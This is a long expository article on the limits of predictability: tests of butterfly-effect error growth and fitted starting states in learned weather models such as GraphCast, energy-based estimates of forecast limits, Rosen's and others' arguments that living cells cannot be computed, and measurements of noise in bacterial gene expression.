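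None of the learned models reproduced this in a physically consistent way. In Pangu and Aurora, tiny errors grew slowly from the start, with no thunderstorm stage. Errors grew faster early on in GraphCast and GenCast, but because of numerical noise. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM produced noise on graphics processors, the chips people normally use to run these models, but none on ordinary processors. The table compares the six tests.

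| Test | ICON | Learned models without noise | Learned models with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do tiny errors grow unusually fast at first? | Yes | No | Yes, by widely varying amounts |
| Do they grow mainly where it rains? | Yes | No | No |
| Does their pattern differ from that of ordinary forecast errors? | Yes, the correlation is about 0.2 | No, it is above 0.5 | Varies |
| Are they largest at small scales after 12 hours? | Yes | No | Partly, because of noise |
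| Does air flowing apart or together cause most of the growth? | Yes | No, only 30–40% | No |
| Do ever smaller starting errors stop extending the forecast? | Yes, at 12–13 days | No | To some extent, at 15–17 days in the clearest cases |

The noise probably comes from rounding. Learned models on graphics processors calculate with fewer digits, and the rounding errors can be larger than the tiny differences that Selz and Craig added. These chips can also give slightly different answers when they repeat the same calculation. Running GraphCast on an ordinary processor reduced the differences between runs to about a fifth of their previous size. Selz and Craig could also recognise the noise because, at small scales, it stopped growing at less than a tenth of the level that real errors would reach.

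The last test used 45-day forecasts with ten sizes of starting error, from 100% of today's down to 0.1%. A forecast counted as useless once the error energy reached a quarter of its maximum, so the resulting limits are shorter than ones based on when errors stop growing. ICON's finest version needed too much computing power for this test, so it was run on grids of 20 to 80 kilometres. Even on these coarser grids, reducing the starting error extended the forecast less and less once the error fell below 10% of today's. In the learned models without noise, each reduction kept extending the forecast by the same amount.

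Selz and Craig think the training data explain the failure. The networks learned from analyses and reanalyses, whose errors are about a thousand times as large as the differences between the experiment's starting states. A network could not learn from such data what a tiny difference does. A network that minimises its average error will also tend to give nearly identical forecasts for nearly identical starting states. This would explain why size and design made so little difference. Aurora has 1.3 billion adjustable parameters, about 35 times as many as GraphCast, and even NeuralGCM's physical equations did not help.

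The fault hardly matters yet for everyday forecasting. Errors in measuring the atmosphere are still so large that the butterfly effect is negligible by comparison, as Sidik (2023) explained in *AI meets its match*. After the first two days, errors also grew at a similar rate in all the models that Selz and Craig tested. They suggest that exceptions could occur when large groups of thunderstorms form over North America, or when a tropical cyclone turns into a mid-latitude storm.

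The fault matters when researchers use a learned model to estimate the intrinsic limit. Results from Pangu and Aurora would imply that forecasts could reach any length if measurements were good enough. Selz and Craig trust ICON more because its finest version calculates the rising air in storms from physical equations. That is a good reason, but their test covers only one starting date. It also compares models with another model, so it cannot show directly how the atmosphere would respond to such a tiny change.

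### Starting states fitted to the known outcome

Vonich and Hakim took past weather and searched for starting states from which GraphCast would have forecast it well. A forecast made for a period whose weather is already known is called a hindcast.

Their method is gradient descent. GraphCast starts from the ERA5 reanalysis and makes a forecast, which a program compares with ERA5 at every six-hour step. The program then works out how the total error would change if each number in the starting state were slightly different, and adjusts all the numbers to reduce it:

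new **x** = old **x** − η ∂L/∂**x**

Here **x** is the starting state, L is the total error and η controls the size of the adjustment. The program repeats the adjustment up to 100 times. A fit to several weeks at once can easily get stuck, so Vonich and Hakim began with two days of weather and added three more days at a time.

They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, a year that GraphCast had not trained on. Fitting 14 days of weather reduced the average squared error at day ten by 86%, which means the typical error shrank by about 63%. The squared error fell in every case, by 77% to 91%.

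For 61 of the dates, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days of weather. The anomaly correlation for large-scale pressure patterns stayed above 0.6 until day 27.5 and remained measurably higher than in the unadjusted forecasts until day 33. For most quantities, the fitted forecasts varied about as much as the real weather, so blurring does not explain the improvement.

The starting states improved forecasts less in another model. Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather from all 732 starting states produced by the 14-day fits in GraphCast. At day four, these states reduced Pangu-Weather's squared error by 21% on average, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and made some forecasts worse. Their earlier case study of the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest had found similar gains in both models and suggested that model error mattered little. The larger sample shows that many of the adjustments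 compensate for faults in GraphCast.

Still, the 21% may understate how much the starting states improved. GraphCast uses two adjusted states six hours apart, but Pangu can take only one. Pangu also has no inputs for vertical wind or rain, and Vonich and Hakim had to convert the states to its finer grid. However, both models learned from ERA5, so Pangu's better forecasts are not fully independent evidence about the atmosphere.

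### Evidence about the atmosphere or about GraphCast?

Vonich and Hakim argue that large-scale weather must be predictable for at least about 30 days, because GraphCast followed the real weather for that long. They suggest that fast error growth in thunderstorms may have only a weak effect on large weather systems. If so, learned models' failure to reproduce this growth would not be a serious fault. Selz and Craig conclude instead that a model without realistic small-scale error growth is a poor guide to the intrinsic limit of predictability.

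Part of the disagreement is about what "limit" means. In a twin experiment, the limit is the time after which two nearby starting states lead to unrelated weather. Vonich and Hakim define it as the time after which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the forecast error. The two limits can be very different. If the atmosphere follows fixed rules and a forecaster has a perfect model, the true starting state gives a perfect forecast forever, however fast small errors grow. So one good starting state does not refute the two-week limit, which concerns what happens to all the nearly correct states.

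GraphCast is not a perfect model, so the search for a good starting state could have failed. But chaos makes such a search easier, as Lorenz's doubling rule shows. Suppose three coin tosses come up heads, tails, tails. Let numbers below ½ stand for heads and numbers above ½ for tails. Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, which matches the tosses. Every series of tosses has a starting number that matches it, and about ten decimal places are enough for a series of 30. But because the number was chosen to fit those tosses, it doesn't help predict toss 31.

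Errors in GraphCast double in about a day, so a small adjustment can change the forecast enormously weeks later. Fits longer than 14 days required increasingly fine adjustments, so Vonich and Hakim needed extra digits for them. The 27.5 days of useful skill also fall within the 32 days of weather that they used for the fit, so matching that weather doesn't count as a successful forecast.

However, the weather is much harder to match than a row of coins. The program could adjust only two states and had to match 128 later ones, so it had about 1.6% as many numbers to adjust as to match. Successive states resemble each other, which makes the task easier than that figure suggests. But the average adjustment was about as large as the normal error in an analysis, so the good fits did not require implausible weather. A poor model of the atmosphere would be very unlikely to fit so well on all 732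 occasions.

Vonich and Hakim also argue that their method differs from an adversarial attack, in which tiny changes to an image make a neural network misidentify it, because such attacks increase a network's error and their method reduces it. Ten times as many rounds of adjustment brought no appreciable further gain. The adjustments also have a physical pattern, on average strengthening the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Measurements from weather balloons suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. Twelve fits to a different reanalysis gave similar results.

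The physical pattern is good evidence that the method corrects some real errors in ERA5, but those errors account for little of the improvement. When Vonich and Hakim added the average adjustment to ordinary starting states, the squared error fell by only 1 to 2%. Nearly all the improvement came from adjustments specific to each date, which the program found using the weather that followed.

Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they have no way to find these starting states in real time. Waiting to observe the weather needed to find them would not help. At day 15, the forecasts fitted to 32 days of weather had about as much error as ordinary forecasts at day five, so a forecaster who knew the weather up to day 15 would do better to start a new forecast from the latest analysis.

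A physics-based model that represents thunderstorms would be a better test, and Vonich and Hakim suggest trying their adjusted starting states in conventional models. If those forecasts stayed close to the real weather for much longer than usual, the adjustments would have to be doing more than steering GraphCast. Until someone does this, the experiment shows that GraphCast can follow a month of real large-scale weather. It is much weaker evidence that almost perfect knowledge of today's atmosphere would be enough to predict the weather a month from now.

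### The estimate of 129 days

Zoltan Toth, Wei Zhang (not the Zhang who led the 2019 study) and colleagues published a much longer limit in 2026. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* gives their estimate as 129 days, plus or minus 7. Toth objects that twin experiments depend on assumptions about errors too small to observe or model, so he and his colleagues based their estimate on the atmosphere's energy.

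One argument for a limit on weather prediction starts from an imaginary atmosphere that exchanges no energy with its surroundings. If it followed fixed rules, someone who knew its state perfectly could predict its weather forever. The real atmosphere absorbs sunlight, whose photons have random properties that nobody can know in advance. This adds noise at the smallest scales, which gradually spreads to larger ones. According to this argument, no usable trace of the starting state remains once new energy has replaced all the old.

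Even on this argument, forecasts would be useful for at most about 71 days, not 129. Adrien (2026), in *La limite de prédiction météorologique serait de... 129 jours*, reports that useful forecasts could gain at most about 57 days on today's 14. Any skill between days 71 and 129 would be too faint for today's forecasts to show.

An earlier calculation makes it possible to check the energy figures. Osácar, Membrado and Pacheco (2019), in *Residence time of energy in Earth's atmosphere and in the Sun*, divided the energy in the atmosphere by the rate at which it enters. Above each square metre of ground there are about 2.56 billion joules, and 531 watts flow in, mostly as radiation from the Earth's surface:

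2,560,000,000 J / 531 W ≈ 4,820,000 seconds ≈ 56 days

Counting only the energy that the atmosphere itself radiates to space, about 228 watts in the same figures, gives 130 days. The result can more than double depending on which energy flows one counts. Some of the original energy remains after either period, about 37% if new energy mixes evenly with the old.

The link between energy and predictability is weaker still. According to Osácar and colleagues' figures, the motion of the air makes up only about 0.05% of the atmosphere's energy. Most of the rest is heat and the energy air has because of its height. Forecasters want to know the pattern of winds and storms, which can change completely while most of the heat stays in the atmosphere. A pattern can also persist after its energy has been replaced, as a hurricane does. Toth told Physics World that the idea of equating the two times "came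 to us intuitively". The figure of 129 days is not a firm upper bound without a proof that replacing the energy erases the information.

The 129-day upper bound could be correct even if the actual limit were 15 days. Toth is right that ICON cannot show what happens at scales much smaller than its grid, but the 129-day calculation leaves out error growth, which still occurs in the atmosphere. If noise from sunlight grew as tiny errors do in ICON, it would ruin a forecast within about two weeks. Toth agrees that future forecasting technology will determine how much of the 129 days anyone can use.

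### Comparing the limits

The estimates range from 10 to 129 days partly because researchers define "limit" differently, and only estimates that use the same definition are directly comparable. Ensembles usually have longer limits than single forecasts. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2015 study by Buizza and Leutbecher in which ensemble forecasts kept some skill for up to about 23 days.

| Source | Method | What "limit" means | Estimate |
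|---|---|---|---|
| Charney and colleagues, 1966 | Extrapolation from a five-day doubling time | Errors have grown too large for day-to-day forecasts | About 2 weeks |
| Zhang and colleagues, today's errors | Repeated runs of ECMWF's model | Differences between runs stop growing | 10–12 days |
| Zhang and colleagues, a tenth of today's errors | The same | The same | 14–15 days |
| Judt and Selz | Twin experiments with models that represent large storms | Differences between runs stop growing | About 17 days in mid-latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
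| Selz and Craig, ICON | Starting errors reduced to 0.1% of today's | Error energy reaches a quarter of its maximum | 12–13 days |
| Buizza and Leutbecher | Ensemble forecasts | Forecasts are no better than long-term averages | About 23 days |
| Vonich and Hakim, useful skill | GraphCast with starting states fitted to the known outcome | Anomaly correlation falls to 0.6 | 27.5 days |
| Vonich and Hakim, any skill | The same | Adjusting the starting state no longer measurably helps | 33 days |
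| Toth, Wei Zhang and colleagues | Energy in the atmosphere and radiation at its upper boundary | New energy has replaced all the old | At most 129 (±7) days |

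## Arguments that living cells cannot be simulated

Some philosophers and theoretical biologists argue that simulations of cells have a limit unrelated to the growth of small errors. Most of their arguments start from the fact that a cell makes its own parts.

### Three separate claims

People who say that nobody can simulate life may mean that a computer program cannot be alive. This is a claim about realisation, and it could be true even if a program predicted everything a cell does.

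They may mean instead that a cell's behaviour is not computable, so no step-by-step procedure could work it out, even with unlimited time and memory. An example from mathematics is the busy beaver problem, which is to find how long the slowest program of a given length runs, counting only programs that eventually stop. A program that could solve this for every length could also decide whether any given program will ever stop, which Turing proved impossible. If cells were like this, every simulation would fail in some cases, however good its data.

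A more modest claim is that a cell's behaviour is computable but takes too much computing. Atom-by-atom simulations usually advance about two millionths of a billionth of a second per step, so Syn3A's 105-minute cell cycle would need about three billion billion steps. Even at a thousand steps a second, that would take 100 million years. But faster computers or a less detailed model would shorten the time. The Illinois simulation of a dividing cell left out most of the atomic detail and took six days.

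### Rosen's loop of causes

The American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen made the best-known case that cells are not computable. He began work on it in 1958 and presented it most fully in his book *Life Itself* (1991).

Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) explain in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* that Rosen borrowed two kinds of cause from Aristotle. If b = f(a), one answer to why the result is b is the material cause, a, which is the material that went in. Another is the efficient cause, f, which turned a into b. When a baker makes bread, flour is a material cause and the baker is the efficient cause. In physics, f is usually a law of nature, and there is little more to say about where it came from, whereas an organism makes its own f.

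Rosen described this with three maps, or rules that turn one thing into another. The first is metabolism:

B = f(A)

A is the food, B is everything the cell makes from it, and f is the set of enzymes that convert A into B. *Autopoietic and (M,R) systems* (Letelier, Marín and Mpodozis, 2003) gives the example of hexokinase, an enzyme that attaches a phosphate group to the sugar glucose. Hexokinase changes the glucose without being changed itself, so it is an efficient cause.

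Enzymes eventually break down, so the cell needs a repair process, Φ, that makes new ones out of the products of metabolism:

f = Φ(B)

The repair process also wears out, so something must make it too. Rosen called this map replication and wrote it as β:

Φ = β(f)

The name is misleading, because β replaces worn-out repair machinery and has nothing to do with producing offspring.

Now something has to make β, and something else has to make that, without end. Rosen avoided the endless series by letting B, which the cell already makes, do the job of β:

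Φ = B(f)

This works only if Φ is the only possible repair map that turns a particular product b into f. Then b and f together identify Φ, so b can serve as the rule that leads from f to Φ. For example, if Φ has to be a rule of the form "multiply by some number" and it turns 3 into 12, it must be "multiply by 4". If Φ could be any rule, it might instead be "add 9". Letelier and colleagues note that the condition seldom holds, so it is an extra assumption about organisms.

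With the loop closed, the cell makes all its own efficient causes. Rosen called this closure to efficient causation, and systems that have it (M,R)-systems, for metabolism and repair. The food, A, still comes from outside. *Closure causal* (2013) explains that such a system is closed in its organisation but exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings. Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010), in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, say that the basic idea, that an organism must make its own catalysts, is not controversial, but its implications are disputed.

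### Why Rosen thought no machine could have the loop

Rosen stated his argument in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies things through the relations between them. A category consists of objects and arrows. If one arrow leads from X to Y and another from Y to Z, the category also has an arrow from X to Z. The objects can be sets, and the arrows functions between them. This suited Rosen because a set of functions can itself be an object, so one function can produce another.

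Rosen's proof also relies on two ways of describing a system. *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* (Chu and Ho, 2006) explains them more carefully than he did. An analytic model is a set of measurements of the whole system. For example, an analytic model of a car might include its speed and number of passengers, and a fuller one would add its mileage and fuel. Rosen associated combining measurements in this way with an operation called the direct product. A synthetic model combines descriptions of separate parts, which he associated with the direct sum.

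Rosen defined a mechanism as a system for which the two approaches always agree, so that taking it apart exactly reverses putting it together. He counted every Turing machine as a mechanism. Turing described this idealised computer in 1936 as a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

In the proof itself, Rosen used a slightly different loop, in which f makes Φ directly. This gives f two jobs, turning food into products and making the repair process. He then supposed that the cell was a mechanism and looked for a contradiction:

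1. In a mechanism, each job belongs to its own part. So f must consist of f₁, which turns A into B, and f₂, which makes Φ.
2. The cell has to make both f₁ and f₂. That gives Φ two jobs, so it must consist of Φ₁ and Φ₂.
3. Now f₂ has to make both Φ₁ and Φ₂, so it must split as well, and the problem starts again.

However many times the parts split, at least one part has nothing to make it. Rosen concluded that a cell is not a mechanism and that no Turing machine can fully simulate it. In *Drawing the Boundary Between Subject and Object* (1993), he argued more generally that causes in a machine form chains or branching trees, never closed loops, and that any system with a closed loop must therefore have models that no computer can run.

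Mathematicians normally prove that something is not computable by showing that anyone who could compute it could also decide whether any given program will stop. Moore's proof about the particle that imitates a computer works this way. Rosen did not connect cells to any problem already known to be uncomputable, so his conclusion depends entirely on his definition of a mechanism.

### Does the proof work?

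Chu and Ho object to Rosen's rule that each job in a machine belongs to its own part. They imagine a Turing machine built in one half of a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that change state according to simple rules, with the other half blank. If they built the machine in the other half instead and left the first half blank, a square that had done some of the machine's work would still follow the same rules but would no longer do any of that work. What a part does therefore depends on the rest of the system, even in a computer. A laptop's processor also does many jobs without having a separate piece for each. If ordinary machines break Rosen's rule, the fact that cells break it too does not show that they differ from machines.

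Chu and Ho proved in 2007 that the two kinds of model never agree completely for a finite system with more than three states. In a pack of cards, for example, suit and rank together identify every card, but nobody can divide the pack into one pile in which only the suit varies and another in which only the rank varies. The two measurements therefore do not correspond to two separate parts. By Rosen's definition, then, no finite system with more than three states would be a mechanism, and that includes every real computer.

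Chu and Ho wrote that Rosen's conclusion "might be correct, but as it stands now it is unproven".

Aloisius Louie, a former student of Rosen's, answered in 2007 that Chu and Ho had used the wrong definitions, including that of "mechanism". He added that Rosen had proved his theorems, and that a proven theorem cannot have counterexamples. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, replies that a theorem about arrows applies to living things only if the arrows describe them correctly, which is partly an experimental question. Louie's complaint about definitions is partly justified, because Rosen left several terms vague and Chu and Ho had to fill in the gaps. But the proof still needs a definition of "mechanism" that includes real computers and makes the rule of one job per part true of them.

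### Loops that computers can run

Other critics tried to build the loop that Rosen thought impossible. Mossio and colleagues used the lambda calculus, a mathematical language that can express everything a Turing machine can compute. In this language, any expression can serve as a function, an input or a result, which is what Rosen's loop requires. Writing fA for "f applied to A", the three maps become

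fA = B

ΦB = f

Bf = Φ

Replacing B and Φ in the second equation leaves an equation for f alone:

f = ((fA)f)(fA)

Here f appears on both sides of the equation, but the lambda calculus has a standard operator, Y, that turns any expression M into a solution of x = M(x). If G is the rule that turns x into ((xA)x)(xA), then f = YG solves the equation, and B and Φ follow from it. Mossio and colleagues describe the result as a program f that writes a program B, which writes a program Φ, which writes f.

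Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) defend Rosen in *Genealogies of organizational closure*. They object to this solution because Rosen required a computation to stop after a finite number of steps, and they are right that it fails this test. To work out f from the formula, a computer must work out fA, which requires f, so it loops forever without producing anything.

But other loops do stop. Programmers have written rings of programs as puzzles. Each program prints the complete text of the next and then stops, and the last prints the first. Every program in the ring is the product of another, and an ordinary computer can run them all.

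Rubin and colleagues also argue that checking whether a closed loop will finish amounts to solving the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. But Turing proved only that no single procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop. It is often easy to show that a particular program will. A cell simulation also does not need to reach a final answer. Like a weather model, it only has to calculate each state from the previous one in a finite time.

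Korbak removes the circularity by adding time, which Rosen's maps leave out. Without it, f appears to depend on Φ while Φ depends on f. In a real cell, today's enzymes come from earlier repair machinery, which came from still earlier enzymes. Once each item is assigned a time, the loop becomes a chain that a computer can simulate one step at a time.

Suppose a cell has 100 units of enzyme M and 60 of enzyme R. Each hour, a tenth of each breaks down, and every ten units of one enzyme make one unit of the other. After an hour the cell has 96 units of M and 64 of R. After two hours it has 92.8 and 67.2, and the amounts eventually settle at 80 each. Simple arithmetic is enough to calculate these amounts, even though each enzyme depends on the other for its production.

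Rubin and colleagues call such simulations "finite unrollings of an infinite causal chain". But predicting what a cell will do doesn't require the whole chain, because a simulation can start from the cell's present state, which already contains the enzymes that earlier enzymes made.

Rosen's defenders also argue that his loop is impredicative. An impredicative definition picks something out by referring to a group that includes it, as in "the tallest person in the room". Rosen pointed out that ordinary mathematics needs such definitions, and he thought no machine could handle them. Mossio and colleagues reply that the loop is circular without being impredicative, and that impredicative systems can be computable anyway. System F, a formal language that influenced the design of programming languages, relies on impredicative definitions, and every program in it eventually stops.

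Rosen's proof therefore fails to show that cells are not computable, but part of his argument still holds. A program running on a Turing machine never builds the head that reads it. Mossio and colleagues accept that a computer cannot be closed to efficient causation in the way that a cell is, although it can simulate a system that is. This supports the claim that a program cannot be alive. Rubin and colleagues have moved some way towards the same position. They say they use "non-computable" to mean that no algorithm can fully capture how an organism produces the conditions for its own existence, not that simulation is impossible.

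### Autopoiesis and the membrane

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed a similar idea in the early 1970s, which they called autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that make both the components that keep the network going and the boundary that separates the system from its surroundings.

A cell meets both conditions because it makes its own enzymes and its own membrane. A clock meets neither, since its gears do not make new gears and a factory made its case.

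The membrane distinguishes autopoiesis from several related ideas. In an autocatalytic set, for example, chemicals speed up one another's production. Letelier and colleagues point out that such a set works only if something holds the chemicals together, and that the chemicals do not make this container themselves. Rosen's diagram has no boundary either, so a purely mathematical structure could satisfy it.

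Letelier and colleagues extended Rosen's conclusion to autopoietic systems. They argued that every autopoietic system is an (M,R)-system, because its network makes all its own efficient causes. An (M,R)-system need not be autopoietic, since it need not make a boundary. If no (M,R)-system is computable, then no autopoietic system is either. This last step is valid, but it depends on Rosen's theorem, and without a sound proof of that theorem the argument gives no independent reason to think that cells are uncomputable.

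It also conflicts with some of the earliest work on autopoiesis. In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe illustrated the idea with a computer program. Substrate, catalyst and link particles move on a square grid. When two substrate particles meet next to a catalyst, they combine into a link. Links join into chains, and a chain can close into a ring around the catalyst. Substrate can pass through the ring, but the catalyst and loose links cannot. Occasionally a link in the ring breaks down and leaves a gap. Loose links formed inside the ring then drift into the gap and close it.

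In 1997 Barry McMullin and Varela rebuilt the program and found that the published description had left out a rule in the original code that stopped loose links near the ring from joining one another. Without this rule, the links clumped together inside the ring and could not reach the gaps. When they added the rule, the ring repaired itself again.

Letelier and colleagues took the discovery as support for their view, saying that the closure in the 1974 program came from how the code was written rather than from the network of simulated reactions. But the missing rule was an ordinary instruction, which the computer followed. The episode shows that the 1974 description was incomplete, not that a complete description would be impossible.

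Rubin and colleagues make a better objection, which is that the programmers put the catalyst on the grid and nothing in the network can make another. By Rosen's standard the system is not closed, because it does not make the catalyst, its most important efficient cause. The program shows that a computer can simulate a network that builds and repairs its own boundary, but it is not a complete example of a self-making system. An added rule for making catalysts would be just as computable as the other rules.

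### A simulated boundary and a physical one

The British philosopher Margaret Boden accepted that programs can imitate life but denied that they can be alive. According to Letelier and colleagues, she argued in 1999 that nobody could design a living system without a real metabolism. In her view, an organism takes in energy and uses it to build and maintain its own body. The computer running the 1974 program uses electricity, but the simulated ring does not use that energy to hold itself together. Its boundary is a pattern of stored numbers that does not physically enclose anything.

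Dorin (1996), in *Computer Based Life, Possibilities and Impossibilities*, gives a more detailed argument for the same conclusion. The parts of a cell form a unit because of where they are and how they physically act on one another, whereas the parts of a program are united by logical rules about which instruction comes next. Moving the instructions to different places in the computer's memory does not change the program. The ring on the screen is only one of countless ways to display the stored numbers. Dorin allows that people might one day build a living machine, but says that the machine would be alive, not the program running on it.

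One objection is that a running program is also a physical process, since it consists of changing voltages in a chip. Dorin answers that these voltages do not build or maintain the chip.

Much of this disagreement is about how to define life. Maturana and Varela's definition of autopoiesis requires a system to form a unit "in the space in which" its components exist, and a simulated ring might do that on its grid. But they counted a system as living only if it was autopoietic in physical space, which nearly rules out living programs by definition. Someone who thinks life is a matter of organisation alone has no reason to accept that restriction.

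Boden's and Dorin's arguments support only the claim that a program cannot be alive. A simulated membrane that lets the right amount of glucose through can still help predict how fast a bacterium will grow.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Cells also make new cells, which at first sight seems impossible for a machine. To build a copy of itself, a machine would need a complete plan of itself. The plan is part of the machine, so it would have to include a plan of the plan, then a plan of that plan, and so on without end.

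The mathematician John von Neumann found a way round this in the late 1940s. His machine has four parts:

- a constructor, which can build any machine from a description of it, given enough supplies
- a copier, which duplicates descriptions
- a controller, which runs the other two in the right order
- a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller

The controller first runs the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller from the description. It then runs the copier, which duplicates the description, and adds the duplicate to the new machine. The new machine then has all four parts and can reproduce in turn.

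The description does not need to describe itself, because the machine uses it in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Cells also use DNA in both ways. They follow its instructions to make proteins, and they copy it before dividing, regardless of what it codes for. Von Neumann worked this out several years before anyone knew the structure of DNA. The rings of programs that print one another use the same method.

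Von Neumann designed a self-reproducing machine in detail for a cellular automaton in which each square can be in any of 29 states. He died before finishing the work, and Arthur Burks completed it for publication in 1966. Programmers have since run working versions on ordinary computers. These versions show that self-reproduction alone does not put a system beyond computation, and that a machine can make another as complicated as itself.

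Rosen argued in 1959 that von Neumann's idea of a self-reproducing machine was logically inconsistent. According to Rubin and colleagues, one of his reasons was that von Neumann had confused a universal computer, which can carry out any calculation, with a universal constructor, which can build any object. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to build such a machine out of metal or molecules, because being able to calculate a design does not guarantee being able to make it. But the working versions show that self-reproduction inside a cellular automaton is consistent. They do not show that the machine is alive or that it is a good model of a cell, since its squares never wear out and it needs no food.

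Maturana objected on biological grounds that von Neumann's machine reflected a mistaken idea of cell division. A bacterium grows and splits, and each half inherits part of the old membrane and some of the old ribosomes, whereas the machine assembles a copy of itself from a plan. This is a good reason not to use the machine as a model of cell division, but it does not prevent simulating division in another way.

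### Can anyone write adequate equations for a living system?

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make a later argument that does not depend on Rosen's loop in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue mainly against the possibility of artificial intelligence that matches human intelligence, which they think would require a mathematical model of the human brain and mind. But they base the argument on features that all living systems share, so it applies to cells too.

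Landgrebe and Smith argue that mathematical models are good enough to predict or reproduce behaviour only in fairly simple systems, such as planets moving round the Sun, or in simple aspects of complicated ones. Living systems constantly take in energy, their parts interact differently depending on the situation, and new kinds of part can appear.

They also say that living systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic system, such as repeated rolls of a fair die, a long enough record shows how often each kind of state occurs, and those proportions stay the same in future. In a non-ergodic system, the past may be a poor guide because the system keeps entering new states, and a model trained only on the old ones may fail.

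William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, replied to Landgrebe and Smith in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He argued that they had shown at most that such models cannot be built with today's mathematics, and that a model need not be perfect to be useful.

Weather forecasting supports Rapaport's second point. The atmosphere also takes in energy constantly, and no model of it is complete, yet ECMWF's forecasts are useful up to about ten days ahead. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that living things, unlike the atmosphere, produce new kinds of parts. This difference is real, but how much it matters depends on what someone wants to predict.

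Their argument is that nobody can write down the right rules for a cell, and without those rules a computer has no correct model to run, however powerful it is. This is an extreme form of the obstacle of wrong or missing rules, and it is also different from uncomputability in Turing's sense. Biologists can test how serious it is by building models and checking their predictions.

### Possibilities that nobody can list in advance

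Giuseppe Longo, Maël Montévil and Stuart Kauffman argued in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012) that evolution has no fixed state space. A pendulum's state always consists of the same two numbers, but they argued that the important variables in evolution are the traits and functions of organisms, and that evolution keeps creating new ones.

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman give the example of the swim bladder, a gas-filled sac that keeps a fish from sinking or floating upwards. Biologists think it evolved from the lungs of early fish. It also gave bacteria or worms a new place to live. Nobody who studied the early lungs could have listed all the later uses, any more than someone could list every possible use of a screwdriver. A model of evolution would need those uses as variables, and nobody can write equations for how the variables change without a complete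 list of them. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman concluded that no law determines the course of evolution, and that each new trait makes others possible without causing them.

One objection is that a simulation does not need a list of functions. It could follow atoms, whose possible positions and speeds are known in advance, and let the functions appear by themselves. In a related point about Rosen, Chu and Ho argued that a function such as "keeps the fish level" is an interpretation of what a part does within a larger system, so it never appears in a list of states. A simulated fish would not necessarily sink because the list omits that function.

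In practice, this objection does little to show that evolution can be predicted. Proteins 200 amino acids long could have about 10²⁶⁰ different sequences, far more than any computer could examine. Mutations also depend partly on chance, so even a perfect simulation would give only one of many possible histories. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman are therefore right that nobody can predict the long-run course of evolution in detail, whether or not they are right that it has no laws.

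Longo also co-wrote the 2009 paper that made Rosen's loop computable, so he does not think closure makes life hard to calculate. The paper suggests that closure may leave out something essential about living systems and that a richer definition might create obstacles to computability, but it does not identify one.

New functions matter more for long-range predictions than for short-range ones. In a long-running experiment by the American biologist Richard Lenski, the bacterium *E. coli* grew in flasks that contained citrate, a chemical it could not normally use as food when oxygen was present. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on the citrate. A simulation whose rules treated citrate as inedible would have missed this change. Over a single generation, the same simulation could have left out that possibility with almost no loss of accuracy.

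## What measurements in living cells show about their predictability

Genetically identical bacteria in the same flask differ in size, growth and the amounts of protein they contain. Chaos could cause such differences by making cells that start almost alike soon diverge, as happens with weather. But chance reactions can also cause them without chaos, and biologists have measured how large that effect is.

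### Two colours in one bacterium

One bacterium may contain twice as much of a protein as its neighbour because the gene for that protein happened to be more active, or because the whole cell is better supplied, for instance with ribosomes. Elowitz, Levine and colleagues (2002), in *Stochastic Gene Expression in a Single Cell*, separated these causes by giving *E. coli* two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein, one altered to produce a cyan protein and the other a yellow one. Both copies had the same promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls how often the cell reads a gene. They were also equally far from the point where the cell starts copying its chromosome, so a cell would usually have the same number of each.

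A well-supplied cell makes more of both colours, while a chance event at one copy changes only one colour. The variation that the colours share is called extrinsic noise, and the variation that they do not share is called intrinsic noise. Let c and y be a cell's cyan and yellow brightness, each divided by its average over all the cells, and let ⟨ ⟩ stand for an average over cells. Then

intrinsic: η_int² = ½⟨(c − y)²⟩

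extrinsic: η_ext² = ⟨cy⟩ − 1

total: η_tot² = η_int² + η_ext²

Each η is the typical variation as a share of the average.

| State of the gene | Brightness | Intrinsic noise | Extrinsic noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully on, in a strain without the repressor protein | 100% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 7.7% |
| Mostly off, because of the repressor | 3% | 25% | 33% | 41% |
| On again, after a chemical disabled the repressor | 100% | 6.3% | 9.8% | 11.7% |

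A biologist could predict some of the extrinsic noise by measuring more about the cell, such as how much repressor it contains. Intrinsic noise would remain even between two cells with identical contents. It also spreads, because a protein whose amount varies by chance adds extrinsic noise to every gene it controls.

### Why rare molecules vary most

Suppose a cell makes k molecules of a protein per hour, at random moments, and each molecule has a chance γ per hour of breaking down. The number of molecules settles around N = k/γ. Let V be the variance, the average squared distance from N. Every time a molecule appears or disappears at random, V grows a little, and these events happen at a total rate of k + γN. But a cell with too many molecules also loses more of them per hour, which pulls the number back towards N. The result is

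dV/dt = k + γN − 2γV

V stops changing when it equals N, because k = γN. The typical fluctuation is the square root of V, or √N, which is 1/√N of the average. A molecule with 10 copies therefore fluctuates by about 3 copies, or 32%, and one with 10,000 copies fluctuates by about 100, or 1%. The simulated Syn3A cell described earlier has about 60,000 proteins of roughly 450 kinds, an average of 130 copies of each. A protein with that many copies would fluctuate by about 9% under this rule.

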